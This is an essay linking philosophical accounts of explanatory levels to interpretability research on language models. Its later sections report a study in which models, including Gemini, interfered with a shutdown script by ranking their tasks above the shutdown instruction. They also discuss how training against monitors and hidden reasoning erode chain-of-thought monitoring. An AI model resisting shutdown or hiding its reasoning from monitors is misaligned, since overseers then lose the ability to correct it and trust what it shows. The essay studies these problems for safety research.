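*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) adds the idea of *conditional irrelevance*. The exact shade matters to whether Sophie pecks, but once we know that the target is red, it makes no further difference. This resembles lumpability, in which knowing the system's exact state within a group does not improve predictions of which group it will be in later. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea and allows for partial cases. If Sophie pecked harder at brighter reds, knowing that the target is red would tell us whether she pecks but not how hard.

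*High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that interventionist standards lead to explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. Sophie's case shows how both could happen. A record of how she responds to every possible mix of wavelengths omits nothing, so by these standards it does at least as well as "red". At the other extreme, "the target was of a kind that makes Sophie peck" matches her behaviour perfectly but explains nothing.

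Woodward answers the first problem by saying that nobody ever has the complete physical description. This is a fair answer for pigeons but not for neural networks, because researchers can read every weight and activation exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as a paradox, since researchers know everything about a network at the lowest level and still don't understand it. The case for describing networks at a higher level must then rest on what people can do with the description.

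### Patterns that save effort

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full record. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. A full record takes one bit for each of the 900 dots, but "ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter.

The pattern can survive a lot of noise. If a printer flips 1% of the dots at random, someone can describe the pattern and then list about nine exceptions. Each position takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. If the printer flips 25% of the dots, listing the 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, more than the full record. The most efficient codes would still need only about 730 bits, so the pattern is real by Dennett's definition. If the printer flips half the dots, no code can shorten the record on average,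 so the pattern is gone.

Sophie's behaviour compresses in the same way. Recording whether she pecks at each of 1,000 targets, half of them red, takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the targets' colours and the rule "she pecks at red" only has to record her mistakes, which takes about 80 bits if she makes ten. A rule that lists every shade of red makes the same predictions but takes longer to state. "She pecks at the kind of target that makes her peck" is short, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies the kind. Compression therefore rules out both extremes that worry Franklin-Hall.

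Dennett uses the *Game of Life*, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to show how much less computation a higher-level prediction can need. A cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. Some groups of cells behave like objects, such as the five-cell "glider", which moves diagonally across the grid. In principle, someone could use such objects to build a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps, or by working out what a good chess player would do. The second method is far quicker, but it fails if the program plays badly or a stray glider hits the machine.

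Two people may also find different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple rule that is often wrong, and the other a complicated rule that is wrong less often. If both make money by betting on their predictions, Dennett sees no need for a further fact about which pattern is real. The better choice depends on how serious mistakes are and how much calculation a person can do.

Compression isn't enough for an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. The path of the car's shadow also compresses well and predicts where the next shadow will fall. It seems to contradict Dennett's claim that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has found a causal power, but Dennett adds that people should be able to test such a power by changing things. For instance, a "Free Lunch" sign should draw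 a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning should matter more than changing the colour of its letters. With that condition, Dennett's view fits well with Woodward's. A good high-level explanation is short, and interventions on the things it mentions have the effects it predicts.

### Doubts about levels

All of these views compare higher and lower levels, but Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, doubts that nature has levels at all. Potochnik mainly criticizes the hierarchy found in many biology textbooks, which runs from molecules to cells, organisms and ecosystems. Potochnik thinks that scientists impose this structure on the world and then mistake it for something they discovered, which leads them to underestimate how often things at very different scales affect each other.

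In *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, Potochnik and McGill (2012) suggest replacing fixed levels with scale. An ecologist can ask which processes matter over a few metres or across a continent without assuming that those processes will correspond to levels such as the organism or the ecosystem.

Explanations can't always be ranked by level. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* lists reasons the Titanic sank, including the iceberg, poor-quality rivets, a lack of binoculars and pressure on the crew to finish the voyage quickly. Rivets are smaller than the ship, but it makes little sense to ask whether the lack of binoculars is at a higher or lower level than the rivets.

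This counts against assuming that a network has one correct level of explanation, whether neurons, features or circuits. The graph for the Dallas question already mixes the words of the prompt with features and groups of features. Levels in List's sense need not form a single ranking, so this doesn't undermine them.

### Top-down, ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about which level to start from. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for working from the top down. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and a terabyte-sized model may have no accurate explanation short enough for a person to follow. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer methods that begin with a high-level property, such as honesty, and look for a matching pattern across many neurons.

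In a simple version of this approach, researchers run a model on honest and dishonest statements and calculate the average difference between the two sets of activations. They can then add this difference to the activations to try to make the model more honest. The best evidence for the approach is that such changes often work, even in large models whose circuits nobody has traced. But changing a behaviour doesn't explain how the model produces it, and researchers have to know which property to look for.

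Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the opposite approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which is to aim for a complete understanding of how networks work. Gao argues that an understanding of the real mechanism should stay reliable in situations nobody has tested. Gao and colleagues had just trained small transformers in which almost all the weights were zero. On a set of simple tasks involving computer code, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss.

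One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head then used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. This is about as complete as explanations of a trained transformer get. However, models like this one can take hundreds of times as much computing power to train as ordinary models of similar ability, and they are far smaller than the models people use.

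Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the ambitious approach assumes people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt it for large models. The small circuits support it for simple tasks, but neither side has shown whether it holds for hard ones.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a third position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend starting with a concrete problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring progress on a task that stands in for the real goal. Their group had found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes built on features from sparse autoencoders.

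Another study from the group examined models that interfered with a script meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. When the researchers read what Google's Gemini model had written while working, it seemed to be treating its assigned tasks as more important than the instruction to allow the shutdown. The resistance disappeared when they added a sentence that gave the shutdown priority, so they could explain the behavior without analyzing the model's circuits.

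Pragmatic researchers have to accept that the stand-in task may differ from the real problem in important ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's open problems. They treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations, and say it isn't yet clear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

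The three approaches conflict less over truth than over where to direct effort. The pragmatic explanation is proportional when the question is whether a model will resist a particular shutdown instruction, because a full circuit would add detail that makes no difference. The case for the ambitious approach is much stronger when the question is whether the model has a dangerous tendency that nobody has thought of, because researchers can't design a probe or a stand-in task for it.

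### Treating the level as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues recommend waiting for evidence before choosing a level. Researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at the level where their method found something. Hu and colleagues would treat this as a hypothesis and test it against adjacent levels.

If a researcher finds a neuron that responds to some property, the next step is to check whether other neurons carry the same information. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for a task variable and could still decode the variable from the rest. If a researcher instead finds a pattern across a whole population, the next step is to check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

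The next step is to work out how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement, but this didn't establish whether each half maintained the plan by itself or needed the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An explanation in terms of two linked modules captures this relationship, which a list of neurons that predict the movement would leave out.

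Finally, researchers should base the explanation on whatever stays the same when the parts change, then return to the original question. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to repeat these steps more than once. They warn that the choice of measurement affects every step. For example, the result of copying activations from one run to another can depend on how researchers construct the second input.

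The advice is sensible, but Hu and colleagues illustrate it with past experiments and don't try the whole procedure on a new case. Researchers looking for what stays the same across training runs can also keep choosing more general descriptions until they reach an empty one, such as "the model turns text into more text," which is true of every run. To avoid this, they have to decide in advance what the explanation should predict, and reject any level of description too general to predict it.

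### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This high-level account is in words, so people can read it without a probe or a dictionary of features. In the shutdown study, it gave the researchers their main clue.

The written steps are also part of the process that produces the answer, because the model takes them as input when it generates the next words. Researchers can therefore change a step to test whether the model uses it. Suppose a model calculates 48 × 7 + 15, writing 336 for the multiplication and 351 for the total. A researcher can change the 336 to 346 and let the model continue. If it now answers 361, it is using the written step. If it still answers 351, it has probably calculated the answer in some other way or corrected the error.

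What a model writes can also differ from what it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas without writing "Texas". When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach. But the features they found worked along two paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other determining its last digit.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies one cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developers want. It lists other possible causes, such as training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade. The paper endorses an earlier argument that developers are lucky to have readable reasoning and can't take it for granted.

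Models are also becoming less dependent on writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. If that continues, more of the important steps will happen in activations, and someone who sees only a short answer won't be able to tell whether the model reasoned little or just didn't write its reasoning down.
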